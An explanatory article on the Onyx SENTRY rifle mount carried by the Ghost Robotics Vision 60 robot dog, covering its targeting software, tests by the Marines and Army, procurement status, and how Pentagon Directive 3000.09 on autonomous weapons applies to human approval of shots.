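# The Onyx SENTRY gun on the Ghost Robotics Vision 60 robot dog

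## How the robot, the gun and the targeting software work together

SENTRY is a remote weapon system, a rifle on a powered mount that a person aims and fires from a distance using cameras. Software in the camera unit searches for people, vehicles and drones and alerts the operator when it finds one. Onyx Industries, a defense equipment company, makes the mount and the unit that fires the rifle. Its partner OKSI, an imaging firm, makes the camera unit and its AI. The gun can stand on a tripod, but it became widely known on the back of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia. In *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators (Updated)*, Altman and Parken (2024) reported that US Marine special operators had two Vision 60s with SENTRY guns, which their command then described as under evaluation.

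The US Army has a different armed Vision 60, called Lone Wolf, which press accounts often confuse with the one carrying SENTRY. *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested* (Trevithick, 2024) describes its AR-15-type rifle, its "Lone Wolf" sight and a turret with the logo of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. No known source connects that turret to Onyx.

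### The robot as a gun carrier

The Vision 60, which the military calls a quadrupedal unmanned ground vehicle, or Q-UGV, carries the gun, so its most important specification here is its payload. Kenneally, Ghost Robotics' chief executive, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that the robot can carry 22 pounds of added equipment. The robot weighs about 105 pounds according to Steinberg (2026), in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, and 112 pounds according to the specifications in Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion*, so it can carry roughly a fifth of its own weight. The 22 pounds must cover the rifle, ammunition, mount, cameras and any extra radio. Onyx's firing unit weighs less than four pounds. Onyx and OKSI give no weights for the mount or the camera unit, so it is unclear how close an armed Vision 60 comes to its limit.

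The robot's legs are the reason to mount a gun on it rather than on a small wheeled robot. Kenneally told the subcommittee that it crosses sand, rocks, ice and snow, climbs stairs, and after a fall can right itself or carry on upside down, though a rifle turret on its back would presumably prevent it from carrying on upside down. On one charge it walks for a little over three hours at about 2 miles an hour, or about 10 km, and Ghost Robotics warns that terrain and payload change the distance. Standing still with its sensors, computer and radio on, it lasts 21 hours. For a gun that watches a fence or a road, the standby time is probably more useful, though SENTRY's motors and processor would shorten it if they ran off the robot's battery.

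A person steers the Vision 60 from a tablet, with or without a pair of joysticks, while watching its video. The robot can also repeat a recorded route or follow a scripted mission without being steered. This autonomy applies only to walking, not shooting. Ghost Robotics' control software detects people and vehicles and shows them on a map, but it is a separate product from SENTRY's targeting software.

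Most of the robot's military work has involved no weapon. In 2023, by Kenneally's account, Vision 60s were patrolling the perimeters of eight US Air Force bases. Pedrazzini (2023), in *49th SFS unveils newest robotic companions*, photographed one of these patrol robots at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico that April. A customer can attach a gun without redesigning the robot, because its body accepts standard military accessory rails and its electronics supply power and network connections to attached equipment.

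### The parts of SENTRY

Onyx's X360 is a motorized pan-tilt mount that aims the rifle by turning from side to side and tipping up and down. Soldier Systems' *ONYX Remotely Actuated Weapon*, a trade-show report from October 2022, lists 360 degrees of rotation, 40 degrees of elevation and "slew-to-cue", meaning that the mount turns automatically toward a direction supplied by a sensor or program. According to *X360 Gimbal*, a page from the French reseller Scopex, the operator can set left and right limits on the sector of fire. The mount can be moved by a remote controller, by an algorithm, or through a cable by someone inside a building or vehicle. The X360 does not require a gun, and Onyx also offers a sensor-only version of SENTRY.

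The firing unit is the Remote Actuated Weapon, or RAW. An AR-type rifle has an upper receiver, which holds the barrel and bolt, and a lower receiver, which holds the trigger mechanism and takes the magazine. RAW replaces the lower receiver with one that fires on a remote command. The customer supplies the upper receiver, so a military unit can keep barrels and calibers it already uses. In October 2022, RAW was at technology readiness level 6, the Pentagon's grade for a working prototype.

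Eric Shell, Onyx's head of business development, told Altman and Parken that the Marines' two guns were in different calibers. One fired 7.62x39mm, the cartridge of the original Kalashnikov rifle, and the other fired 6.5mm Creedmoor, a longer cartridge that US special operators use in precision rifles. Onyx refers to RAW "in its various calibers". Because the two cartridges differ in length, they probably need different lower receivers.

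OKSI supplies the Digital Imaging System, which combines a daylight camera with a long-wave infrared camera. The infrared camera forms an image from the heat that bodies and engines give off, so it works in darkness. A processor inside the unit runs the recognition software. OKSI's *Intelligent Remote Weapon System* claims that the unit can scan, detect, classify, track and report targets autonomously. Because the processing happens on the weapon, it can detect targets without sending video to a distant server. Approval still requires a communications link, because the operator has to see the target and send an answer back.

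That link is a mobile ad hoc network, in which each radio relays traffic for the others, so it needs no fixed tower. Targets appear in ATAK, a map application that US forces run on Android phones and tablets to see where friendly units and reported threats are. Shell also said that SENTRY works over "any comms network" and from anywhere in the world. By that description, an operator on another continent could do the same job as a soldier nearby, though with a much longer delay.

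Before SENTRY, OKSI (Opto-Knowledge Systems, Inc.) did government-funded research on infrared imaging. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's summary of one project, *Improved Infrared Imaging with Variable Resolution Achieved via Post-Processing*, lists automatic target recognition and passive ranging with low-cost sensors among the uses for the work. In 2020, OKSI won a $1.5 million Army award to develop target recognition and aim-point selection for soldiers' small arms, according to InKnowVation, a database of small-business research grants. The functions OKSI now advertises for SENTRY closely resemble those the Army requested for that project.

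### One engagement, in order

The companies' descriptions are short, but together they give a fairly clear sequence.

1. Set the sector (operator). A person walks the robot into position and fixes the left and right limits of the area to cover.
2. Scan (software). The mount sweeps between those limits while the cameras run.
3. Detect (software). The onboard processor picks out a patch of the image that resembles something in its training.
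4. Classify (software). It labels the patch as a person, a vehicle or a drone.
5. Track (software). It follows the object from frame to frame. Shell described this as locking on.
6. Estimate the range (software). It works out the distance from the camera image alone, without a laser.
7. Alert (software). It places the target on the ATAK map and notifies the operator.
8. Approve or refuse (operator). The person looks at the video and decides whether to engage.
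9. Fire (operator's command, carried out by RAW). The software assists with the aim, and the firing unit releases the shot.

Six software steps come before the human decision and shape it. The operator chooses among candidates the software has picked out and gets no alert about anyone it misses. If the rifle and cameras turn together on the X360, as the integrated design implies, tracking a person also keeps the muzzle pointed at them before anyone has approved a shot.

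The software's labels are also coarse. An undated trade notice, Soldier Systems' *Stop by the OKSI booth at ADS Warrior East and Learn More*, lists recognizing people, vehicles and drones and estimating a person's pose and activity among the imaging system's capabilities. It lists weapon detection and ranking threats by priority as enhancements "coming soon". At that stage, the operator had to tell a rifle from a shovel on a video image that might be small, grainy or thermal.

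In its marketing, OKSI writes that the operator can "assign and forget, or actively control" the system, and the reseller Scopex adds on its page for the tripod version, *Remote Tactical Sentry System*, that it can "operate autonomously". These phrases could mean that an operator assigns the cameras a sector or an object to watch and does other work until an alert arrives. They could also mean that the gun needs no further instruction once someone has given it a target, which would conflict with step 8. The first reading fits the other evidence better. Shell described man-in-the-loop fire control to Altman and Parken, and Onyx promised automated detection "while keeping the human in the loop" in a January 2024 press release, which sUAS News published as *Onyx Competes in AFWERX Challenge, Presents SENTRY RWS Remote Weapon System*. None of these descriptions explains what enforces the approval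 step, such as a physical switch or a software setting that blocks the trigger, or what the gun does if the radio link drops after an alert.

### Ranging without a laser

A laser rangefinder gives a precise distance, but it emits a beam that an enemy with the right sensor can detect. According to Soldier Systems, OKSI's system gives off no detectable energy. That suits a gun meant to stay hidden, but the software has to infer distance from a picture.

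OKSI has not published its method. A common one relies on apparent size. If an object of true height H appears h pixels tall through a lens with focal length f (also in pixels), its range R is

R = f × H / h

The range estimate can be wrong if the software errs in H, the real size it assumes from the object's label, or in h, the size it measures in the image. Assuming a focal length of 5,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall covers about 44 pixels at 200 m, and an error of one pixel shifts the estimated range by less than 5 m. A drone 35 cm across covers about 9 pixels at the same distance, so a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by 20 to 26 m. Drones also come in many sizes, and one twice as large at twice the distance looks the same in the image.

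*DroneDAR* (Peterson, Mayers and Han, 2026) describes estimating the distance to small drones in long-range imagery as "challenging" because their apparent size varies extremely, backgrounds are cluttered and visual cues are noisy. The research covers single-camera ranging in general and did not involve SENTRY.

An error in range causes an error in aim because bullets fall. A bullet averaging 600 m/s takes a third of a second to cover 200 m and drops about 55 cm on the way, so the rifle has to tilt upward slightly to compensate. If the range is wrong by 20 to 26 m, the bullet passes roughly 5 to 7 cm below or above the intended point. That hardly matters when the target is a person's torso, but it can cause a miss when the target is a drone 35 cm across and much thinner than it is wide.

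### Why a drone is a hard target

Movement makes the problem worse. The following figures are simple arithmetic with round numbers, not test results, and don't describe any particular drone or rifle.

Suppose a drone crosses in front of the gun at 15 m/s, 200 m away, and the bullet again averages 600 m/s. The drone moves 5 m during the third of a second that the bullet is in the air, so the gun has to aim 5 m ahead of it, which requires correct estimates of the drone's speed and direction. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves half a metre in the same time.

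The human decision also adds delay. If the operator takes two seconds to look at the alert and approve it, the drone travels 30 m. The gun can still hit the drone if the operator approves a target rather than a point in space, because the software can keep tracking during those two seconds and then recalculate the aim. But the software must not lose the track, and the drone must stay where the gun can reach it. Distance between the operator and the gun adds more delay. A round trip through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second, and the drone covers another 7 or 8 m in that time.

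The gun's elevation also limits where it can aim. The 2022 figure of 40 degrees of elevation most likely means 40 degrees above level. On flat ground, the gun could then not point at a drone flying at an altitude of 100 m if the drone was within about 119 m horizontally (100 m divided by the tangent of 40 degrees). If the 40 degrees is instead the whole arc, half above level and half below, that distance would be about 275 m. Either distance would change if the robot stood on a slope.

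Together, the two limits leave little time to fire. If the same drone flies straight toward the gun at 100 m altitude and the software raises the alert at a straight-line distance of 200 m, the drone is then about 173 m away along the ground. It has 54 m to go before it passes above the gun's reach, which takes 3.6 seconds at 15 m/s. A two-second approval uses more than half of that time, and the bullet also needs a fraction of a second to reach the drone. Earlier detection would leave more time, so detection range is one of the most important things to know about the system.

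An Army system for a larger vehicle shows what a gun needs to shoot down drones. Barth (2026), in *Kinetic C-UAS Industry Day gathers armament experts for networking, tech updates*, describes the system, called BLADE, which adds a precision radar and fire-control software to a vehicle's remotely operated gun and points the gun at "a continually calculated intercept point". The radar measures distance directly, and the software uses the target's distance and movement to calculate how far ahead of it to aim. OKSI advertises tracking, passive ranging and aimpoint selection for SENTRY, but the trade notice does not mention that calculation. The X360 can carry a radar or a laser rangefinder, according to the reseller Scopex's catalogue, *RIFLE OPTICS AND OTHER WEAPON ACCESSORIES*, but no account of the armed Vision 60 mentions either one. On this evidence, the claim that SENTRY detects drones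 is plausible, but nothing public supports the much larger claim that it can reliably shoot them down.

### What the makers have published about performance

Onyx and OKSI have published no hit rate, false-alarm rate or detection range for SENTRY. They list the system's functions but not how often each one works, at what distance, or in what weather.

The closest available figure comes from OKSI's earlier Army research. According to InKnowVation's summary, the company ran real-time target recognition on militarily relevant targets "at ranges out to 3 km". That figure can't be assumed to apply to SENTRY, because the research used mid-wave infrared cameras along with long-wave and visible ones, whereas OKSI mentions only long-wave infrared for SENTRY's thermal imaging. The 3 km figure is also only the longest range tested, and the summary gives no success rate at that or any other distance.

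Onyx demonstrated SENTRY in Las Vegas on January 18, 2024, at an event run by AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force. The company's press release includes no results from the demonstration. In the release, Onyx's founder, Michael Cadice, looked forward to "accelerating the path to a fully deployed solution", which suggests that Onyx considered the product unfinished a few months before the Marines' evaluation became public.

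The missing false-alarm rate matters especially for a weapon that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the software checks one image a second and wrongly flags one in every 10,000. It would check 86,400 images a day and send the operator about nine false alerts, few enough to examine carefully. At one in 1,000, the operator would get about 86 a day, or one every 17 minutes. An operator who has dismissed dozens of shadows and stray animals may look less closely at the next alert and miss a real target.

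SENTRY can be mounted on a tripod or on a robot, but a good shooting result from the tripod would not show how accurately it shoots from the Vision 60's back. A tripod on firm ground hardly moves, while the robot stands on twelve motorized leg joints, and recoil pushes against all of them.

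## What the Marines and the Army tested

Most public information about SENTRY's trials comes from Onyx, which sells the gun. The Army has disclosed a little more about its own armed Vision 60, Lone Wolf, mainly in photo captions and in a spokesman's answers to a reporter. No known source reports that either weapon has shot down a drone.

| Date | Place | Weapon | Target | Published result | Who described it |
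|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 26, 2023 | Reception for US lawmakers | Lone Wolf | None (display) | None | Army |
| January 18, 2024 | Las Vegas | SENTRY, with no mention of a robot | Not disclosed | None | Seller |
| By May 2024 | Not disclosed | SENTRY on two Vision 60s | Not disclosed | None | Seller; the Marines confirmed only that they were evaluating the robot |
| By May 2024 | Dyess Air Force Base | SENTRY on an unknown number of robots | Not disclosed | None | Seller |
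| July 31 to August 8, 2024 | Fort Drum, New York | Lone Wolf | Not disclosed | None | Army |
| September 2024 | Saudi Arabia | Lone Wolf | Static ground targets | "Engaged", with no hit count | Army |

### SENTRY's demonstration and the Marine evaluation

The January 2024 demonstration in Las Vegas looks more like a sales presentation than a weapons test. In a press release on sUAS News, Onyx called the AFWERX program behind it "market research", a way for the Air Force to see what companies could offer. The theme was equipment for setting up bases quickly, and Onyx proposed using SENTRY to watch over friendly forces or keep an enemy out of an area. The release mentions neither a robot dog nor live fire, so the company may have shown only the mount, the cameras and the detection software.

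SENTRY became widely known in May 2024 through SOF Week, a special operations conference and trade show in Tampa, Florida. There, Eric Shell of Onyx told Altman and Parken that Marine Forces Special Operations Command (MARSOC) was using two armed Vision 60s. He said the robots were "doing tunnel work, as well as perimeter security," but could not specify where. Shell also indicated that Dyess Air Force Base, in Texas, was experimenting with SENTRY-armed robots for perimeter security.

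MARSOC replied the next day, May 8. It said it was evaluating the robot as one of many ground robotics technologies and was "not fielding this capability at this time", meaning it was not issuing the robot to units for regular use. It added that possible payloads included weapons, surveillance equipment and electronic warfare equipment. It warned that Onyx's comments "may be more indicative of their current or future offerings."

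MARSOC's reply settles the robots' status, but it neither confirms nor denies that the command had two SENTRY guns, and it does not mention tunnels, live fire or results. There is some evidence for the guns beyond Shell's remarks, because Onyx had released a video of what Altman and Parken identified as one of the command's robots. Shell is the only source for the tunnel and perimeter work and for the Dyess trial. The Dyess trial is plausible, because the Air Force already used unarmed Vision 60s to patrol bases, but no known Air Force statement supports it.

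Tunnels and perimeters would also test different parts of the system, so success in one would not imply success in the other. Distances in a tunnel are short, so an error in the range estimate hardly matters, but rock and concrete can block the radio link the operator needs to give approval. The link is easier to maintain on a perimeter, where the harder problem is watching for hours without sending the operator too many false alerts.

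### Lone Wolf's first appearance

The Army showed Lone Wolf to lawmakers almost a year before the news about MARSOC. Roaten (2023), writing for the defense publisher Janes, photographed it at a reception on July 26, 2023. Bhavanjot Singh, who manages autonomy work for weapons at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), told Roaten that the Army was fitting the Vision 60 with various sensors to see how well it could perform reconnaissance and other missions. The Army was also exploring whether the robot could carry the XM7, a new 6.8mm infantry rifle.

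This was an experiment, not a plan to buy armed robots. The Defense Post reported that the Army had already mounted an M4A1 carbine on a Vision 60. Asked about the XM7 idea, a DEVCOM spokesman said technology demonstrations "don't necessarily represent or result in formal service-wide research programs". Military.com's *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) repeats this remark. No known source reports that a Vision 60 ever fired an XM7, and the Lone Wolf robots photographed in 2024 carried an AR-15-type rifle.

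Lone Wolf may belong to a larger project. *Wolf Pack* (Vazquez, 2023) outlined a set of interchangeable weapons for robot dogs, with AI tracking and fire control. They included an M4 rifle, an AT-4 anti-armor launcher and a 40mm loitering munition, a small flying weapon that can search for a target before diving into it. The connection is a guess based on the similar names and the use of an M4-type rifle in both efforts. Vazquez does not mention Lone Wolf or the Army in the summary.

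### Operation Hard Kill

The Army's 10th Mountain Division and DEVCOM organized Operation Hard Kill, which ran from July 31 to August 8, 2024, at Fort Drum, New York. Manufacturers brought counter-drone equipment and got feedback from soldiers who had faced drone attacks overseas, according to Defense One's *Anti-drone ‘shoot-out’ lets experienced soldiers wring out latest gear* (2024). The exercise included live fire, but not every weapon there necessarily fired at a drone.

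Two Army photographers recorded the robot dog in August 2024. Estrada's August 1 caption describes a four-legged vehicle with an "artificial intelligence-enabled rifle operated by industry partners" (*10th Mountain Division and DEVCOM collaborate to counter UAS threats*, 2024). On August 8, Bowers photographed a sergeant examining "the Lone Wolf weapon-system" (*Operation Hard Kill*, 2024). Estrada's caption suggests that company staff, rather than soldiers, were operating the gun. If so, even a good performance would not show how well a soldier could use it after ordinary training.

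Trevithick worked out most of the technical details from the Army's pictures and video. The turret sat on the front of the robot's back, with a laser aiming device on its side and what looked like a thermal sight on top. A small camera was mounted on a mast at the rear. People in the video appeared to control the gun from tablets. It is unclear whether a radar or another sensor elsewhere could direct the turret, which would help greatly against drones. The Army has not explained what the "artificial intelligence" in the rifle does.

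Major David Endter, the lead planner of Hard Kill, told Defense One that the event did not include first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. These drones are common in Ukraine and can fly at more than 100 mph (about 45 m/s). To hit one crossing at that speed 200 m away, a gun would have to aim about 15 m ahead of it, compared with 5 m for a drone flying at 15 m/s. So even if the gun had hit slower drones at Fort Drum, that would not have shown that it could stop first-person-view drones.

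Major Anthony Padalino, an artillery officer who had dealt with drones in Iraq, said that junior leaders sometimes had as little as sixty seconds to decide whether to shoot a drone down or hold fire because it was friendly. Software that labels an object "drone" does not help them recognize a friendly one unless it also identifies whose drone it is.

### Red Sands

In September 2024 the Army took Lone Wolf to Saudi Arabia for Red Sands, a counter-drone exercise with Saudi forces. *CENTCOM and Saudi Arabian Armed Forces Conduct Third Iteration of Red Sands* (De Dios, 2024) includes a photo of the robot during "rehearsals" on September 18 but gives no target or result. The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024) identifies the rifle as a training variant of the M4A1 because of a yellow device on its muzzle. The Army uses yellow muzzle attachments to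 fire blanks from M4s, so the photo probably does not show live fire.

A spokesman for US Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, told Military.com that the gun engaged several static ground targets. This is the only known official account of what it engaged. The robot was one of several "non-counter-sUAS" systems (those not there to counter small drones) at the Red Sands exercise, alongside 15 counter-drone platforms. After a clarification from US Army Central, Military.com added an editor's note that the robot was not tested there as an anti-drone measure.

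The spokesman did not give the distance, the number of shots or the number of hits. The gun also does not have to track static targets or aim ahead of them, as it would with a drone. The clarification covers only Red Sands. It remains unknown whether Lone Wolf fired during Hard Kill and, if so, what it aimed at.

### How two robots became one story

Press accounts combined these events into a story about an AI robot dog that shoots down drones. TechRadar's *US Army tests a new AI-powered robot dog* describes the robot in Saudi Arabia as "able to shoot down drones" and dates the picture to May 18 instead of September 18. Morris's *army destroys drone targets with miniguns radar robot dogs* goes from the Red Sands robot to the Marines' robots and Onyx's gun without explaining that the Army's robot carried a different weapon. The only drone kill it describes was made by an Apache helicopter,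 though its title suggests that robot dogs helped to destroy drones.

The two guns are easy to confuse because they sit on the same model of robot, both reportedly use AI, and both made news in 2024. The Army also released pictures of Red Sands with almost no explanation, so reporters had to infer the robot's purpose from the exercise around it. The Aviationist, for example, wrote that a counter-drone role "could be assumed".

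The military is also interested in guns that shoot down drones because they could be much cheaper to use than missiles. Military.com put the price of a Coyote interceptor, one of the less expensive counter-drone missiles, at $100,000 a shot, while contractors claimed that AI-guided guns could destroy a drone for a few dollars. Neither figure is evidence that Lone Wolf or SENTRY can shoot down drones.

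There is good evidence that SENTRY and Lone Wolf are different weapons. Bowers names Lone Wolf in the caption, the turret bears the Johns Hopkins laboratory's logo, and Trevithick treats the MARSOC robots as a separate case. There is no known report of an Army test of SENTRY. The Army has not published a parts list for Lone Wolf or named the industry partners at Fort Drum, so the two systems could conceivably share a component, but nothing public indicates that they do.

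Merging them also applies a safety claim about SENTRY to Lone Wolf. Morris wrote that the robot cannot fire on its own, which matches Onyx's description of SENTRY. The Army is not known to have said the same about Lone Wolf. The tablets in the Army's video suggest that a person was controlling it, but they do not show whether someone had to approve each shot.

### Other weapons on robot dogs

US forces have also tried other weapons on robot dogs. In late 2023 the Marine Corps fired an M72, a light anti-armor rocket, from the back of a Chinese-made Unitree Go1, according to The Aviationist. In May 2024 US Special Operations Command confirmed a rapid research and testing contract for CODiAQ (Controller-Operated Direct Action Quadruped), which puts weapons from Skyborne Technologies on a robot dog. White reported in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs* that the contract also supports the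 Marine Corps and the Army. The weapons are a 40mm grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun. White calls the grenade launcher Havoc and the shotgun Chaos, while NextGen Defense reverses the names. Skyborne showed CODiAQ at an Army trade show in 2025 and said that selected US government partners were receiving it for evaluation.

Ghost Robotics has also advertised a Vision 60 with a different gun mount, made by AimLock. Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding* describes a stylized company video in which the robot measures distance with a laser and kills two armed fighters with a Sig Sauer rifle. This promotional video is not evidence of how well the weapon works.

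### Where procurement stands

The US military is not known to have bought armed robot dogs in large numbers. In December 2025 Gavin Kenneally, Ghost's chief executive, told Janes that the military still had no requirement for Q-UGVs of any kind (Roaten, *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*). A large purchasing program normally depends on a requirement, which is a formal statement of what a service needs. The services can still buy small numbers without one, which would explain how Vision 60s came to patrol Air Force bases.

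Kenneally expected new funding in 2026 for a contract with DEVCOM, the command that works on Lone Wolf. Roaten's report does not link that money to a weapon. At the time, Ghost was promoting a mechanical arm for opening doors and disposing of explosives, which it had developed from Army, Marine Corps and Air Force feedback.

No known announcement from 2026 reports a new test, contract or fielding for SENTRY or Lone Wolf. Either effort could still be active, since special operations units often keep equipment trials private. The robot dog work made public that year was unarmed. In April 2026, Army researchers at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, demonstrated sensors and AI software fitted to several platforms, including a robot dog, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*. In September, Steinberg profiled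 the Vision 60 as a scout that enters dangerous rooms before soldiers or police.

The Army has also experimented with arming larger ground robots. Soldier Systems reported that the Army's Armaments Center delivered a Hunter WOLF with a remotely operated .50-caliber machine gun to a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division for a demonstration. The Hunter WOLF is a wheeled vehicle that began as a supply carrier. It has no known connection to Lone Wolf, despite the similar name. A vehicle of that size can carry a much heavier gun than a robot dog with a 22-pound payload.

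Cost may also be a disadvantage for the robot dog. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, noted that many US models are more complicated than the "attritable" ones Ukraine is buying, which are cheap enough to lose in combat. Steinberg put the price of a Vision 60 at about $160,000, and a weapon would presumably add to that. Greater demand for ground robots could therefore favor simpler machines, with armed robot dogs kept for places where wheeled and tracked robots have trouble, such as stairwells and tunnels.

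## What human approval means under Pentagon rules

Onyx promises that SENTRY keeps a human in the loop, so the gun cannot fire at a target until a person approves the shot. Marine Forces Special Operations Command (MARSOC) told Altman and Parken that it follows Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. That policy is less strict than Onyx's promise, because a gun that picks its own targets can comply with it if the right officials approve.

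The marketing phrases "assign and forget" and "operate autonomously" suggest a more independent machine than Onyx describes, and some press accounts reported that the robot can engage targets on its own. Whether these phrases contradict Onyx's description depends on which functions they refer to, and the Pentagon's definitions help distinguish those functions.

### The rule and its three classes of weapon

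The central rule of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not define "appropriate".

The wording is deliberately vague. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. A missile defense gun on a ship and a rifle at a village checkpoint need different controls. Critics say such a flexible standard is hard to enforce. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the phrase is undefined and that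 the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

The directive's glossary is more precise. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can watch and stop. It does not wait for approval.

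Just Security roughly equates "human in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "human on the loop" with the operator-supervised one. If the operator does nothing, the gun will not fire with a human in the loop but will fire with a human on the loop.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and control when the weapon fires, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A SENTRY operator could therefore approve a target and let the software time the shot.

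One approval can also cover several people. The glossary lists a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels as examples of a specific target group, and it excludes general classes of target. An approval might therefore cover "those four men beside the truck" but would not cover "anyone who enters this sector". Just Security points out that if a commander approves an attack on a tank formation and the tanks scatter before the weapons arrive, it is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank. The same problem would arise if the four men ran behind a building and mixed with other people.

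### What the marketing phrases could refer to

"Assign and forget" counts as semi-autonomous if the operator assigns a particular target. The directive classes some "fire and forget" missiles the same way, because an operator selects the target before launch. If the operator assigns an area and the gun fires at whoever appears there, the weapon is autonomous.

"Operate autonomously" could refer to scanning, detection and tracking, all of which the directive allows in a semi-autonomous weapon. The press claim that the robot can engage targets on its own is harder to reconcile with Onyx's promise of human control over firing, because the directive defines engaging a target as using force against it. A reporter may have used "engage" to mean locking on to a target, which would be consistent with that promise.

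A fully automatic mode on SENTRY would matter even if its users left it switched off. Anduril, a defense technology company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out a mission by itself while a person supervises. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must decide whether the drone attacks. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous in use, but a change of settings or orders could make it autonomous.

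The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from high-level review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A SENTRY with an automatic firing mode would need that review even if an operator approved every shot, unless the mode served one of the exempt purposes described below. Onyx has not published what enforces the approval step, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a mode exists.

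### Three ways to use an armed robot dog

Senior officials review the weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins after a program has matured its technology and passed a preliminary design review. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

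| Use of the robot | Class of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects each target | Semi-autonomous | None, if the gun has no autonomous mode |
| The software selects people and fires at them | Autonomous | Before formal development and again before fielding |
| The software selects drones and fires at them while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | None for certain defensive uses; otherwise the same two reviews |

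Onyx says SENTRY's operator selects each target. A gun that works this way is exempt from senior review, but the service that buys it must still test it realistically, conduct a legal review, and certify that its operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The Pentagon must also document why the exemption applies.

MARSOC's evaluation would not have triggered the second review in any case, because the directive defines fielding as operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". MARSOC's statement that it follows Pentagon policy therefore does not show that senior officials ever examined SENTRY.

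The directive does not ban software that selects people and fires at them. If SENTRY worked this way, the officials would have to verify before development, among other things, that the design limits engagements to the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to people who are not targets. Before fielding, they would need realistic test results, which Onyx has not published for SENTRY. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. If the Pentagon bought a finished product, the wording suggests that only the fielding review might apply.

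Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no Pentagon statement denying it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has taken up a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

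The software selects drones and fires at them under supervision. Two exemptions could apply, both limited to operator-supervised weapons and "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.

- The first is for local defense against attacks that are time-critical or that try to overwhelm the defenses with numbers. The weapon must protect either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform, such as a vehicle or ship, with people on board. The gun can be part of a network and does not have to stand at the installation it protects.
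- The second is for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or large.

A robot dog that shot at drones attacking a staffed air base could meet the first set of conditions. One that protected another deployed ground robot, or perhaps itself, could meet the second. A robot walking beside soldiers on foot would fit neither exemption unless it was defending a vehicle that traveled with them, because the soldiers themselves are not an installation or a platform. Neither exemption would let the robot shoot the person flying the drone.

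### Why approval could disappear first against drones

Counter-drone work gives the military its strongest reasons to stop requiring human approval for each shot. A drone can cross the gun's field of fire within seconds, and a two-second decision can use up much of that time. Destroying a drone also raises fewer moral and legal objections than killing a person, and the directive already provides a way to avoid senior review.

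The Pentagon is also pressing its staff to approve counter-drone weapons faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials on November 5, 2026 to record delays and denials of requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote in the memo that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The memo concerns buying and fielding such weapons and still calls for legal reviews, and Vincent does not report any change to the rules on autonomy. But an official who refuses a request now has to account for the refusal, which could favor faster and more automated defenses.

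A gun that fires automatically at drones can still hurt people. A rifle bullet that misses keeps going, and a low-flying drone may have houses or friendly troops behind it. The gun could also shoot down a friendly drone. A human on the loop would have to notice such a problem and stop the gun in the same few seconds that were too short for approving the shot.

### What an approval is worth

Human approval protects people only if the operator has a real chance to disagree with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss something because the machine did not flag it.

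In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors with students in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those without it. Some participants also followed wrong advice from the aid that their instruments contradicted. The students were not trained pilots, so the percentages probably do not apply to Marines. But the first error closely matches a risk with SENTRY, because an operator waiting for alerts may stop searching the video for people the software has missed.

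For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, might then receive advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. This gives some support to the directive's training requirement, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than testing a training course. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

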